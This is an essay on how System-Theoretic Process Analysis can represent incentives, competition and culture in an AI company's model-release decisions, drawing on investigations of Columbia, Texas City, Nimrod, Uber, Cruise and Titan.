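# Representing incentives, competition and culture as control actions in STPA of AI organizations

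## How STPA models an organization, and what it counts as a control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Engineers use it widely in aviation, defence and the car industry. The analyst draws the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback, and then looks for commands that would be dangerous in some situation. A controller can be a manager or a regulator as well as a computer, so the analyst can model an organization in the same way, including a company that develops AI models. But much of what such a company does follows from things that nobody commands, such as how much money it has left, which results it pays people for, a competitor's announcement of a launch, and what its staff consider normal. It is harder to say how far STPA can represent these influences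 than how it treats a command.

STPA is based on a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Nancy Leveson of MIT introduced in 2004, according to *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), a guide from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO. STAMP attributes losses to inadequate control over the system's behaviour, whereas older methods treat an accident as a chain of failures. Under STAMP, a loss can happen while every part works as designed. The main guide to STPA, the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), gives the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, and the software interpreted these as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. Engineers knew the legs did this, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. *A powerful new approach to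 loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) therefore defines risk by how effectively the controls can enforce limits on behaviour, rather than by the probability and severity of failures, as older methods do. A related method, CAST, applies the same theory to accidents that have already happened.

STPA has been applied less often to organizations than to machines. ICAO found from conference papers that aviation analysts had applied it mostly to purely technical systems or to whole organizations together with their technology, and only very rarely to purely social systems. SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) nevertheless covers organizational processes and regulatory groups as well as products. The decision to release an AI model concerns a technology, but people make it among themselves, so it is closer to the purely social systems, on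 which STPA has been tested less.

### An example company

A fictional AI company has investors, a board, a chief executive, a release committee and a safety evaluation team. A regulator and one rival developer are outside the company. The company has finished training a new model. Before customers get it, the evaluation team tests it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice break into computer networks. This normally takes ten weeks. The release committee then decides whether to approve release.

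### Losses and hazards

The analyst begins by identifying losses, which are outcomes that the system's stakeholders would find unacceptable. Here, the losses might be serious harm to people outside the company (L-1) and the loss of customers' trust (L-2).

Next come hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. The example needs only one:

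H-1: A released model has an unresolved dangerous capability [L-1, L-2].

Leveson and Thomas set tests for a hazard that rule out several candidates. "The evaluation team is short of staff" fails because it describes a cause inside one component, and a hazard has to describe the whole system. "The rival launches first" fails because it is outside the company's control. "A model is on the market" fails because a hazard must be a state that the system's designers never want, and the company exists to put models on the market. Investor pressure and competition therefore cannot be hazards here, and can enter the analysis only later, as causes.

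Inverting the hazard gives the safety constraint that a released model must have no unresolved dangerous capability. The analyst can add a second constraint that, if prevention fails, the company must detect the capability and act before anyone is harmed.

In this step, the analyst also chooses the system's boundary. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts that the system's designers have some control over. For a company redesigning its own release process, the rival is therefore outside the boundary.

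### The control structure

The second step in STPA is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. The diagram's terms come from control engineering, and the release committee can illustrate all of them.

In STPA, a committee that decides whether to release a model is a controller because it makes decisions to reach a goal. The process it controls is deployment, which makes the model available to customers. "Approve release" is a control action, which a controller sends down to influence the process. The controller learns the state of the process from the feedback it gets back, which for this committee includes test results before release and incident reports after it.

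STPA also describes a controller as having a process model and a control algorithm. The process model is the set of beliefs on which the controller acts. The committee has beliefs about what the AI model can do and whether testing is complete, and its process model may also include beliefs about the environment, such as when the rival will launch. For human controllers, engineers often use the term "mental model" instead. The control algorithm is the rule or habit that turns those beliefs into control actions. For people this may be a written procedure, but Leveson and Thomas add that training and past experience can also shape it. The committee's written rule might be to approve once testing has turned up nothing unresolved, while the rule it follows in practice is to approve unless somebody objects.

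A first control structure for the company could look like this.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The company | Set safety rules; order a withdrawal | Safety documents, incident reports |
| Board | Chief executive | Appoint or dismiss; set yearly goals | Financial and safety reports |
| Chief executive | Release committee | Appoint members; set priorities | Records of decisions |
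| Release committee | Safety evaluation team | Commission an evaluation | Test results |
| Release committee | Deployment | Approve release; withdraw release | Usage and incident reports |

Leveson explains the control loop to managers in terms of responsibility, which belongs to the controller; authority, which consists of its control actions; and accountability, which works at least partly through feedback. In this table, the evaluation team is responsible for finding dangerous capabilities but has no control action to stop a release.

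Three of the rules that Leveson and Thomas give for such diagrams matter a great deal once the system is an organization.

In the diagram, each controller has authority over whatever is immediately below it. Every downward arrow is a control action and every upward arrow is feedback. A downward arrow requires authority, not just the power to change what somebody does. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but pilots have no authority over air traffic control, so the declaration counts as feedback. Similarly, an alarming test result may halt the release without giving the evaluation team control over the committee. Control requires a decision aimed at a goal, and usually some supervision of whoever is below. It does not have to be a direct order. Leveson and Thomas also count managers assigning priorities and airlines issuing standard operating procedures as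 control.

An arrow means that a channel for the command exists or will exist, not that anyone uses it or obeys the commands sent through it. The diagram includes an arrow from the board to the chief executive even if the board has never overruled him. The diagram therefore shows formal authority, and in the later steps the analyst has to look for differences between that authority and what people actually do.

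The diagram can also show things that are neither control nor feedback. Leveson and Thomas list at least five types of element: controllers, control actions, feedback, controlled processes, and "other inputs to and outputs from components". The last type includes, for instance, information that two controllers at the same level may exchange along a horizontal arrow. This type is defined by what it excludes, so it gives the analyst much less guidance than "control action" does.

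Leveson and Thomas think it matters little if the analyst picks the wrong category. An analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback will miss it when looking for unsafe control actions, but should find the same scenarios in the next step, which covers missing and late feedback. This is a fair argument about mislabeled arrows, but it doesn't apply to arrows the analyst left out of the diagram.

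### Unsafe control actions

In the third step, the analyst takes each control action, such as "approve release", and asks when it would lead to a hazard. This can happen in four ways: the controller does not provide the action, provides it, provides it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

| Kind | Unsafe control action by the release committee |
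|---|---|
| Not provided | Does not approve a corrected model while an older model, already in use, has an unresolved dangerous capability [H-1] |
| Provided | Approves release when the model has a dangerous capability that nobody has resolved [H-1] |
| Wrong time or order | Approves release in week six, before the evaluation team has finished its ten weeks of testing [H-1] |
| Wrong duration | Not applicable, because approval is a single act |

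Under H-1, withholding approval can be unsafe only because an older model is already released and the new one would replace it. Withholding approval of a company's first model could not be unsafe under H-1. If the analyst thinks delay is dangerous for some other reason, such as the company running out of money, Leveson and Thomas would have the analyst return to the first step, since an important unsafe action with no associated hazard suggests that a hazard is missing. The stakeholders can then choose whether to list insolvency as a loss. If they do, approving too late becomes unsafe even when there is no older model to replace, and the analysis has to address the dangers of releasing both too early and too late.

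The last row follows a precedent in the *Handbook*. The *Handbook* leaves the duration entry blank for a flight crew's command to power off the brake computer, because that command has no duration. It covers the problem of the computer staying off too long under a late command to power it on. The corresponding command here is "withdraw release", which the committee may give too late. An analyst could instead treat approval as a standing permission and write that it lasted too long, which would capture the same problem.

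Each entry has five parts: the controller, the type, the control action, the context and a link to a hazard. The context must be the actual condition that makes the action unsafe. Leveson and Thomas reject an entry in which a brake controller acts "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing", because a mistaken belief is a cause and causes belong to the next step. "The committee approves release because the investors are impatient" makes the same error by giving a cause, the investors' impatience, in place of the context.

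STPA is also a worst-case method. The release in week six stays in the table even if the model turns out to be harmless, and even if the company has filters that would probably catch misuse. The analyst therefore doesn't have to argue about how likely harm is. This is a limitation when the subject is incentives, because they often work by changing how likely an action is. A bonus that makes early approval slightly more likely gets the same entry as one that makes it almost certain.

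Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete. This means they cover every way a control action can be unsafe, but only for the control actions the analyst has put on the diagram.

### Loss scenarios

The fourth step identifies loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a safe one would not reach the process correctly or not have its effect there. To explain unsafe control actions, Leveson and Thomas direct the analyst to look for a failure of the controller itself, a faulty control algorithm, unsafe input from another controller, or a process model that does not match reality, often because feedback is bad or missing.

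Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, reorganized this step into four classes, which divide up the control loop. Applied to the approval in week six, they come out as follows:

- Controller behaviour: the feedback correctly shows that testing is unfinished, and the committee approves release anyway.
- Feedback: testing is unfinished, but the summary that reaches the committee lists planned tests as complete.
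- Control execution: the committee does not approve release, yet the deployment engineers receive an approval, perhaps an old one for a limited preview.
- Process behaviour: no approval arrives, and the model goes out regardless because somebody has opened a test server to the public.

Thomas reports that in eight years of trials the new approach always found scenarios that earlier work had overlooked, but concedes that it has more rules and takes longer to learn. His evidence is a list of theses and industrial projects, which is weaker than a controlled comparison. Still, when applied to organizations, the new approach draws attention to a case that is easy to neglect, in which the controller has the right information but makes the dangerous decision anyway. Thomas has the analyst ask why the controller would make this decision, and offers prompts: its responsibilities, its control algorithm,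 its process model, how it interprets what it receives, its internal state, and its other inputs. One of the model answers is, in effect, that the controller also received something else that made the action look reasonable, and the analyst has to fill in what that was.

In a finished scenario, the evaluation team might have completed six of its ten weeks and found nothing. The team reports only completed tests. The committee's working rule is to approve release unless the team has reported a problem, so it approves. The released model may have a dangerous capability that the remaining tests would have found.

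This is a sound STPA scenario. It includes a faulty control algorithm and a gap in the feedback, links both to the unsafe control action, and suggests obvious remedies. It also avoids what Leveson and Thomas call the most common mistake, which is to list single factors ("time pressure") without showing how they lead to an unsafe control action. But it doesn't explain why the committee was considering approval in week six at all.

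### Influences that command nobody

Suppose a company is under pressure to release a product. Its investors will decide in two months whether to put in more money, and everyone at the company knows they would like to see a product on sale. A rival has announced a launch for next month, and the staff have a habit of not raising doubts once a release date is set. The investors cannot order a release, the rival has no authority over anyone at the company, and a habit cannot send a command.

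In principle, STAMP can cover incentives, competition and culture. Leveson and Thomas write that "control is interpreted broadly", count culture, insurance, the courts and individual self-interest among the social controls on safety, and add that the design of incentives can partly control human behaviour. Leveson includes production pressure among the systemic factors behind losses. The instructions for drawing the diagram use a narrower definition, where downward arrows represent commands, control is purposeful, and influence alone does not count as control. The theory's breadth therefore does not determine what an analyst following the procedure must write down.

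That depends on what counts as doing STPA properly, and since 2025 there has been a formal text on the point. Vernacchia (2025), in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard*, speaking as chair of the task force behind the SAE standard, explained that each sub-step has objectives, activities and required deliverables, and that the standard lays down what an analyst must do while a companion document covers how. An influence can stand in one of three relations to such a procedure:

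- Required: the procedure makes the analyst consider the influence. Late feedback is an example, since an analyst who never asks about it has skipped part of the fourth step.
- Allowed: the analyst can put the influence into the model or a scenario, but breaks no rule by leaving it out.
- No place: nothing in the procedure can express it. The four basic steps have no place for a probability, for instance.

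The investors, the rival and the staff's habits together moved the release from week ten to week six, but none of these influences was a command. If the analyst stops at the scenario about the committee's working rule, does the analysis omit something STPA requires, something it only allows, or something it cannot represent?

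## What accident investigations say about pressure, rewards and culture

The company with the impatient investors is fictional, and how STPA treats pressure, rewards and culture would matter little if they seldom contributed to real accidents. Investigators' reports are the best evidence on whether they do. This section draws on reports about six accidents at organizations ranging from a government space agency to two companies that built self-driving cars.

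- In February 2003 NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. Insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch. The main account of the organizational causes is the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003).
- In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City oil refinery killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated the causes. At its urging, BP also set up the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman.
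- In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, published the *Nimrod Review* in 2009.
- In March 2018 an Uber test car driving under computer control killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in 2019.
- In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report came out in January 2024.
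- In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people. The US Coast Guard published its investigation of the operator, OceanGate, in August 2025.

Two of the inquiries had narrower tasks than the rest. The Baker Panel's charter left the root causes of the explosion to the Chemical Safety Board, so the panel described how BP managed safety across five refineries in 2006. Quinn Emanuel mainly examined what Cruise told regulators after the crash and left the technical analysis of the taxi's behaviour to an engineering firm.

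### Money and rewards

The Columbia investigators traced how budget pressure affected the shuttle programme. Between 1993 and 2002 NASA's budget stayed almost flat, so inflation cut its purchasing power by 13 percent. The shuttle programme lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power, partly because in 1994 the White House budget office insisted that any overspending on the International Space Station come out of NASA's human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. NASA also chose to move money from the shuttle to the station, including $190 million in 1997. The shuttle's workforce fell from about 30,000 to about 17,500 over the decade, and NASA put off safety upgrades because nobody knew how much longer the shuttle would fly.

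Some of this is plainly control in STPA's sense, since the budget office had authority over NASA and used it. But it never told anyone to fly with thinner safety margins, and NASA's leaders did not think they were asking for that either. Daniel Goldin, who ran the agency for most of the period, said in 1994 that warnings about budget cuts harming shuttle safety were "a bunch of crap". According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers had little choice but to try to run the shuttle more cheaply. The order concerned accounting, and it affected safety through many later decisions by people trying to comply with it.

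At Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board found organizational and safety deficiencies at all levels of BP, and cited cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest. BP set targets of cutting budgets by 25 percent in 1999 and by another 25 percent in 2005, although much of the refinery was in disrepair. The Baker Panel, which was more cautious, did not find enough information to conclude whether BP had ever deliberately withheld funding from a safety project to save money, but it found that the company had not always provided adequate resources.

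These two findings are compatible. A refinery manager can meet a 25 percent target without turning down a safety request if staff stop making requests they expect to be denied. An investigator who looks for a refusal in the files, or an analyst who looks only for a dangerous command, would then find nothing.

In the Nimrod Review, Haddon-Cave concluded that the Ministry of Defence's priorities had shifted toward financial targets at the expense of airworthiness. Defence chiefs had set a goal of cutting the cost of military logistics by 20 percent. A former senior RAF officer told him that in the 1990s an officer had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 an officer who wanted to get ahead had to be on top of the budget. The 20 percent goal was a command, but an understanding that nobody had to issue, about what earned a promotion, probably did more to shape daily choices.

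Money was also a factor at OceanGate, where the Coast Guard linked financial strain to the company's decision to leave the Titan outdoors over a Canadian winter, exposing the hull to temperature changes that could damage it. In this case, the investigators could attribute a specific decision, made by people with the authority to make it, to a lack of money.

### Competition

Competition appears much less often. The Columbia investigators did name it, but the harm they described came from losing a rival. Competition with the Soviet Union had justified NASA's budgets, and when the Cold War ended, no equally strong political reason replaced it. NASA kept its ambitions, could not get the money for them, and tried to do more with less. The board called this policy environment one of the accident's causal roots. No one commanded the change, and the Soviet Union never had any authority over NASA,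 but its disappearance as a rival affected safety through NASA's budget.

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Tempe crash does not include competition, and neither does Quinn Emanuel's list of reasons for Cruise's failings, although both self-driving companies were competing with other developers to put driverless cars on the road.

Rivalry may have made little difference in these cases, or it may leave poor evidence. Investigators can collect a company's test records, budgets and messages, but a shared belief that a competitor is about to launch may never appear in a document that explains a particular decision. Investigations so far provide much less support for the claim that competition causes accidents in technology companies than for the same claim about money.

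### Culture

The Columbia investigators defined organizational culture as an institution's basic values, norms, beliefs and practices, including the assumptions employees make as they work. They wrote that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". This is a judgment about the culture's importance, which they had no way to measure.

After the Moon landings, NASA staff came to see the agency as a "perfect place" that knew better than outsiders how to fly people safely. In 1986 the shuttle Challenger broke up after launch, and a presidential commission found that NASA had come to treat repeated trouble with a rocket seal as an acceptable risk. NASA had also required a contractor to prove that the launch was unsafe, when it should have asked for proof that it was safe. NASA then moved management of the shuttle to its headquarters and created a new safety office there.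 By 2003, according to the board, schedule pressure, a silent safety programme and too little concern about unexpected behaviour had returned.

NASA made only part of the recommended change. The commission wanted the new office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA left each space flight centre with its own safety organization reporting to that centre's director. The old practices may have returned because the culture persisted, because the control structure was still faulty, or both. The case therefore does not clearly show that changing the control structure is ineffective when the culture stays the same.

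BP is a better comparison because one company owned all five refineries. The Baker Panel found a distinct safety culture at each. Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a very open and trusting environment, but BP had not established one at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting. A description of BP's corporate commands alone would not include these differences. All five refineries also shared some weaknesses, including apparent complacency about serious risks and tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. BP had treated falling personal injury rates as a sign that it was controlling the risk of explosions, which gave its managers false confidence.

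The panel also found that BP's headquarters had sent its refineries so many well-meant initiatives that they overloaded the staff, which may have undermined safety. An analyst who examines each initiative as a separate command might find each one harmless.

In the Nimrod case, Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Engineers were preparing a safety case, a structured argument that the aircraft was safe enough. The assumption turned this work into a paperwork exercise without anyone having to order them to do it badly.

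The NTSB's conclusion about Uber is unusually useful because it specifies where culture fits among the causes. The immediate cause was the test car's operator looking at her phone. Contributing causes were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective supervision of operators, and its lack of measures against the inattention that sets in when a machine does most of the driving. The NTSB called all three a consequence of an inadequate safety culture. Uber had also recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. An STPA analyst would have a good chance of finding the weak supervision and the missing second person, but would be less certain to identify the culture behind them.

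Quinn Emanuel's investigation of Cruise found poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a misunderstanding of the company's duty to be open with them. At OceanGate, the Coast Guard described a toxic workplace culture in which the company used dismissals and the threat of dismissal to discourage people from raising safety concerns. Dismissing an employee is a control action in the ordinary sense, but it affected safety largely through the employees who stayed and concluded that raising concerns could get them fired.

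### Informal communication

This heading covers two different problems: people do not pass on what they know, and informal channels replace the official ones.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that organizational barriers had blocked critical safety information and stifled professional disagreement, and that an informal chain of command had developed outside NASA's rules. A control structure drawn from NASA's organization chart would have shown only the official chain of command.

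Staff may not agree that an influence exists. Harold Gehman, who chaired the board, said that some parts of NASA denied any schedule pressure while others complained loudly about it (Government Executive, *Investigators say NASA culture partly to blame for shuttle explosion*, 2003). NASA had openly committed to deliver Node 2, a section of the space station, by a certain date, a requirement the board considered artificial. An analyst who interviewed only the managers who set the schedule might therefore have identified the deadline as a command without learning about the pressure.

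More than 100 Cruise employees knew that the taxi had dragged the pedestrian before the company met California's vehicle regulator the day after the crash, but nobody at the meeting told the regulator. Cruise's representatives planned to play a video of the crash rather than describe it, and internet trouble may have kept officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders or staff had intended to mislead.

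The table sorts the main findings by type and shows whether the investigators connected each one to a decision.

| Accident | Finding | Type | Decision or command named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | Shuttle budget loses 40 percent of its purchasing power | Funding | Yes: the 1994 rule on space station overspending |
| Columbia | Loss of the Soviet rival weakens support for NASA | Competition | No |
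| Columbia | Belief in NASA as a "perfect place" | Culture | No |
| Columbia | Informal chain of command outside the rules | Informal communication | No |
| Texas City | Cost-cutting at a refinery in disrepair | Funding | Yes: the 25 percent targets |
| Texas City | Complacency and tolerance of unsafe practice | Culture | No |
| Nimrod | Promotion depends on managing budgets | Rewards | Partly: the savings goal, but no rule about promotion |
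| Nimrod | Assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway | Culture | No |
| Uber | Inadequate safety culture | Culture | No, though the NTSB named the missing controls that resulted |
| Cruise | "Us versus them" attitude to regulators | Culture | No |
| Cruise | Staff do not tell the regulator about the dragging | Informal communication | Partly: the plan to let the video speak for itself |
| Titan | Shortage of money leads to poor storage | Funding | Yes: leaving the vessel outdoors |
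| Titan | Fear of dismissal silences staff | Culture | Yes: the dismissals |

Funding can usually be traced to somebody's decision because budgets need approval, while culture usually cannot. That makes funding easier to represent in a method built on control actions. However, "No" means only that the investigators did not tie the finding to a decision. There may still have been one, perhaps so long ago that nobody remembers making it.

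### Counts across many accidents

Six accidents are too few to show how common such causes are. *Minimising the Risks of Major Industrial Accidents* (Taylor, May and colleagues, 2018) compares the published investigations of 12 events, including a railway crash in England, a nuclear accident in Japan and a gas explosion in Australia. It identifies ten recurring themes: leadership, operational attitudes, safety management systems, the business environment, oversight, competence, risk assessment, organizational learning, communication, and the management of contractors. Poor safety leadership preceded nearly all the events. In many, commercial pressures such as a very tight schedule led people to take short cuts.

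The ten themes therefore cover culture, funding and communication, but competition and personal rewards have no theme of their own. *Achieving greater resilience to major events* (Taylor, Carhart and colleagues, 2020), a later report on the same 12 events, renamed the business theme "Commercial Pressures" and turned the ten themes into 150 statements of good practice. It also used incentives as one of its worked examples of how causes interact.

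This review is only partly independent of the evidence above, since its 12 events include Columbia, Texas City and Nimrod. The researchers chose the events to cover a wide range of industries, and every one was an accident or a serious failure. Tight budgets and schedules are also common in organizations that have no disaster. The review shows that these influences recur before accidents, but it can't show how much more often they occur before accidents than elsewhere.

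*What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us about accident causation?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2019) covers a broader sample of 73 published studies that had used one of four methods. One is AcciMap, in which the analyst maps contributing factors onto levels running from government at the top to equipment at the bottom. On average, analysts found 13.4 factors at the level of physical processes and the people directly involved, but only 3.2 at the level of government policy and budgets.

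They found the same pattern with HFACS, a checklist for classifying human error and its background. In 22 studies covering 4,456 accidents, analysts recorded skill-based errors, such as slips and lapses, in 53.5 percent of accidents, inadequate supervision in 25.5 percent, and "organizational climate", the category that includes culture, in 8.9 percent. These are weighted averages, and the share for organizational climate differed by 19.4 percentage points between the aviation studies and the others.

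Hulme and colleagues warn against concluding from the low counts that culture and government budgets are minor causes, because the counts may reflect the information available to analysts. Incident reports contain far more about what a pilot did than about how a ministry set its budget. The number of factors at a level also doesn't measure their importance, since one budget rule can affect hundreds of later decisions.

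Only six of the 73 studies used CAST, STPA's counterpart for past accidents. Together they list 291 flaws and classify 68 of them (23%) as "context". Pressures on a decision-maker naturally belong in that category, but it also covers other circumstances. One of the six studies had no entries in it.

In *The big picture on accident causation*, Salmon, Hulme and colleagues (2020) combined 23 AcciMap analyses into a single map with 5,587 contributing factors of 79 types. They concluded that a common set of factors plays a role in major accidents whatever the industry. They also found that the types of failure usually blamed on front-line operators occur at many levels, including among managers and regulators.

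A few studies that drew on large incident databases probably supply much of the total of 5,587 factors. One such study in the earlier review covered 1,014 incidents in outdoor recreation. The AcciMap studies in that review averaged 40 factors each, so 23 typical studies would yield fewer than a thousand. The 79 types are better evidence that causes recur than the total is.

### Whether investigators find what they look for

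All of this evidence comes from people who already had ideas about how accidents happen before they began. Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel studied eight Swedish investigation manuals in 2009 and summed up the problem as "what you look for is what you find". Each manual was based on a model of how accidents happen, and that model determined which causes investigators would look for and where they would stop looking. Investigators whose manual requires them to examine safety culture can therefore be expected to report findings about it.

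An investigator's method can hide organizational causes as well as produce them. In *Unravelling causal factors of maritime incidents and accidents*, Puisa, Lin and colleagues (2018) used CAST to reanalyse 188 reports on passenger ships from 20 investigation boards. They identified 1,250 faulty interactions, such as a wrong instruction or a missing report, and checked whether the original investigators had included each one in their conclusions. The investigators most often left out faults between organizations, such as those between a shipping company and its regulator.

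But CAST has its own assumptions, and one case shows how they can affect its findings. In 2015 an engineer on the cruise ship Le Boreal began to remove a fuel filter from the wrong generator, and a fire followed. Puisa and colleagues listed 11 faulty interactions, four of which the official investigators had missed. One was that the equipment's maker had not told the shipping company about a design hazard. The researchers had no direct evidence for this, but inferred it because they saw no particular reason for a company to knowingly operate a ship with such a serious hazard.

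The researchers started from the principle that people with accurate information, proper training and suitable tools will not act unsafely. This steers the analysis toward bad information and away from bad incentives, though a company trying to save money might have a reason to act unsafely even under those conditions. Leveson's theory does not require this principle, and Thomas's version of STPA explicitly has the analyst consider why a controller would make a dangerous decision with correct feedback. Still, an analyst can apply a method from this family to 188 accidents and sort every fault into control, feedback or both, while giving little attention to money and habits.

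The inquiries were also not fully independent of one another. Leveson advised the Columbia board and later sat on the Baker Panel. Douglas Wiegmann, who helped create HFACS, also consulted on the Columbia accident and joined the panel. Haddon-Cave studied the Columbia report and listed a dozen parallels with the loss of the Nimrod. Some findings may therefore recur because experts carried a way of thinking from one inquiry to the next. This is a greater concern for the findings about culture than for those about funding, which rest partly on budget records.

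Hindsight is a separate problem, because once investigators know the outcome, the steps that led to it seem inevitable. Taylor and colleagues, in their 2020 report, call this "the illusion of retrospective determinism". Findings about culture are especially vulnerable to it, because investigators can find some complacency in almost any organization. Barry Strauch of the NTSB, writing in a personal capacity in *Can we examine safety culture in accident investigations, or should we?* (2015), cites an earlier complaint that it had become "convenient" for investigators to combine their findings and declare a poor safety culture.

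Strauch also describes a study of an offshore drilling platform whose workers had answered a safety culture questionnaire before an accident. The questionnaire missed problems that later interviews and the investigation revealed, including how often workers departed from procedures. The researcher concluded that surveys cannot uncover the assumptions at the core of a culture. But people may look harder for faults after an accident and remember them differently, and the study cannot rule out that this explains the discrepancy.

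For Columbia, however, some evidence predates the accident. In 1989 the US Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the shuttle were 98 percent reliable, there would be an even chance of losing one within 34 flights. A year later a committee chaired by Norman Augustine, an aerospace executive, wrote that NASA was trying to do too much with too few resources, had not responded well enough to valid criticism, and was likely to lose another shuttle within several years. Hindsight cannot explain these criticisms, which are close to the Columbia board's 2003 findings on funding and culture. They are not proof, though, because committees also criticize organizations that never have an accident.

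Studies that do not start from an accident help a little more. Strauch cites a 2014 comparison of US nuclear plants, in which plants that scored better on a survey of safety attitudes tended to do better on measures such as unplanned reactor shutdowns and inspection findings. The relationship was moderate and may run in both directions, since staff probably also feel better about safety when their plant runs smoothly.

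Strauch proposes that investigators examine what a company did and decided, show how its errors led to the accident, and infer what they can about its culture from that, rather than trying to assess the culture directly. This would make the conclusions easier to check and would identify decisions that an STPA analyst can put in a control structure. It would work well for BP's budget targets and OceanGate's dismissals. It would work less well for the belief that the Nimrod was safe because it always had been, since people showed that belief mostly by not asking questions.

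## Where an indirect influence can go in an STPA model

The engineers who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, though nobody had ordered them to. An STPA analyst who suspects that a belief like this could contribute to a loss has to decide whether to record it in the diagram, which mostly shows commands and feedback, or in the accompanying text.

The theory behind STPA was broad enough to include indirect influences from the start. Leveson set it out in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, where she argued that the best accident models would help engineers learn about all the factors in an accident, including social and organizational ones. "Control" in this theory is broader than military-style command and includes shared values. If a company's staff would be ashamed to release an untested model, that shame helps control its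 releases even if no rule forbids releasing untested models.

Leveson and Thomas write that STAMP omits no causes and includes safety culture among the causes of accidents without having to treat it "differently or separately". In 2026 Leveson similarly said that the tools built on STAMP let engineers model, analyse and control cultural and management deficiencies as well as technical ones.

These claims leave open where an analyst should record, for example, that investors are impatient. If culture and pressure get no separate treatment, the analyst has to put them in the parts that every STPA model already has.

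### Seven places for one influence

An analyst could record the impatience of the example company's investors in at least seven places. For each place, the table gives an example, what the analyst then has to examine, and whether the procedure requires or only allows the analyst to consider the influence there.

| Place | Example from the release decision | What the analyst must then examine | Verdict |
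|---|---|---|---|
| Control action | The investors pay a second instalment once a product is on sale | Whether making, withholding or mistiming the payment could lead to the hazard | Required, once the action is on the diagram |
| Control algorithm | The committee approves more readily when money is short | Whether the decision rule is flawed or has become inadequate | Allowed |
| Process model | The committee believes the company will close without a launch | Whether the belief is false, and what produced it | Required if false, allowed if true |
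| Feedback | The evaluation team plays down a worrying result to please the investors | Why the committee gets wrong, late or missing information | Required for the faulty report, allowed for the motive |
| Other input | An investor tells a committee member that she hopes for a launch soon | Whether the information is wrong or missing, and where it comes from | Allowed |
| Requirement on the organization | "No funding deadline may shorten testing" | Who is responsible for meeting the requirement, and whether they do | Allowed |
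| Cause in a loss scenario | The committee approves in week six because the investors are about to decide | How to prevent the scenario | Allowed |

A control action needs authority behind it. A contract that ties a payment to a launch arguably gives the investors some authority over the company, so an analyst who keeps to the drawing rules can put it on the diagram as a control action. A mere wish gives them no authority, so the analyst has to put it somewhere else in the model.

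The process model seems a natural place for the influence, though an analyst who looks there only for false beliefs will miss a true one that pushes the committee toward a dangerous decision. Leveson and Thomas have the analyst consider a controller's beliefs about the future and the environment, which can include the company's finances. But they define a process model flaw as a mismatch with reality, and the committee may be right that the company will close without a launch. NASA's managers, for example, were right that they had less money.

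The same difficulty affects other inputs. The analyst has to trace inadequate information to its source, but the investor's remark is accurate and arrives on time.

The requirements are strictest for feedback. If a scenario depends on bad feedback, the analyst must explain what caused it, because nobody can prevent it otherwise. Leveson and Thomas suggest mostly technical causes, such as a transmission error, a loss of power, or a sensor that measures the wrong thing. The analyst would have to work out independently that a team might tone down its report because it knows what the investors want to hear.

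### What the search covers

The example company's control structure contains nine control actions, from the regulator's safety rules to the committee's power to withdraw a release. The analyst examines each in four ways, which makes 36 questions. None of these questions is about the investors, the rival or the staff's habit of keeping quiet.

This search can find causes the analyst didn't suspect beforehand. Suppose the analyst adds the investors to the diagram, with the second instalment as their control action. This adds four questions, including whether withholding the payment could lead to the hazard. It could, because a company short of money may cut its evaluation team. An analyst who had thought of the investors only as people in a hurry might never have considered that.

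An influence recorded anywhere else gets no such search. The analyst has to think of it while writing loss scenarios, and STPA then offers several good ways to record it. The choice of place therefore matters much more than it seems to, because the analyst must answer a set of questions about the same fact about the investors if it is recorded in one place, but none if it is recorded in most of the others.

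A defender of STPA can reply that nothing is lost, because the analyst explains every unsafe control action in the fourth step. The defender would expect the investors to come up when the analyst asks why the committee approved release in week six.

The search for causes reaches an indirect influence whenever somebody on the diagram turns it into an order. One standard explanation for an unsafe control action is unsafe input from another controller, and the analyst searches that controller's actions in the same way. If the chief executive told the committee to put the launch first, then "sets the launch as top priority while testing is unfinished" is also an unsafe control action, and the analyst can trace it up to the yearly goals that the board set. The search would have a good chance of finding BP's budget targets, or the rule on space station overspending that put pressure on the shuttle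 program. But there is no order to trace if the committee's members read about the rival in the news, or sense what the investors want without being told.

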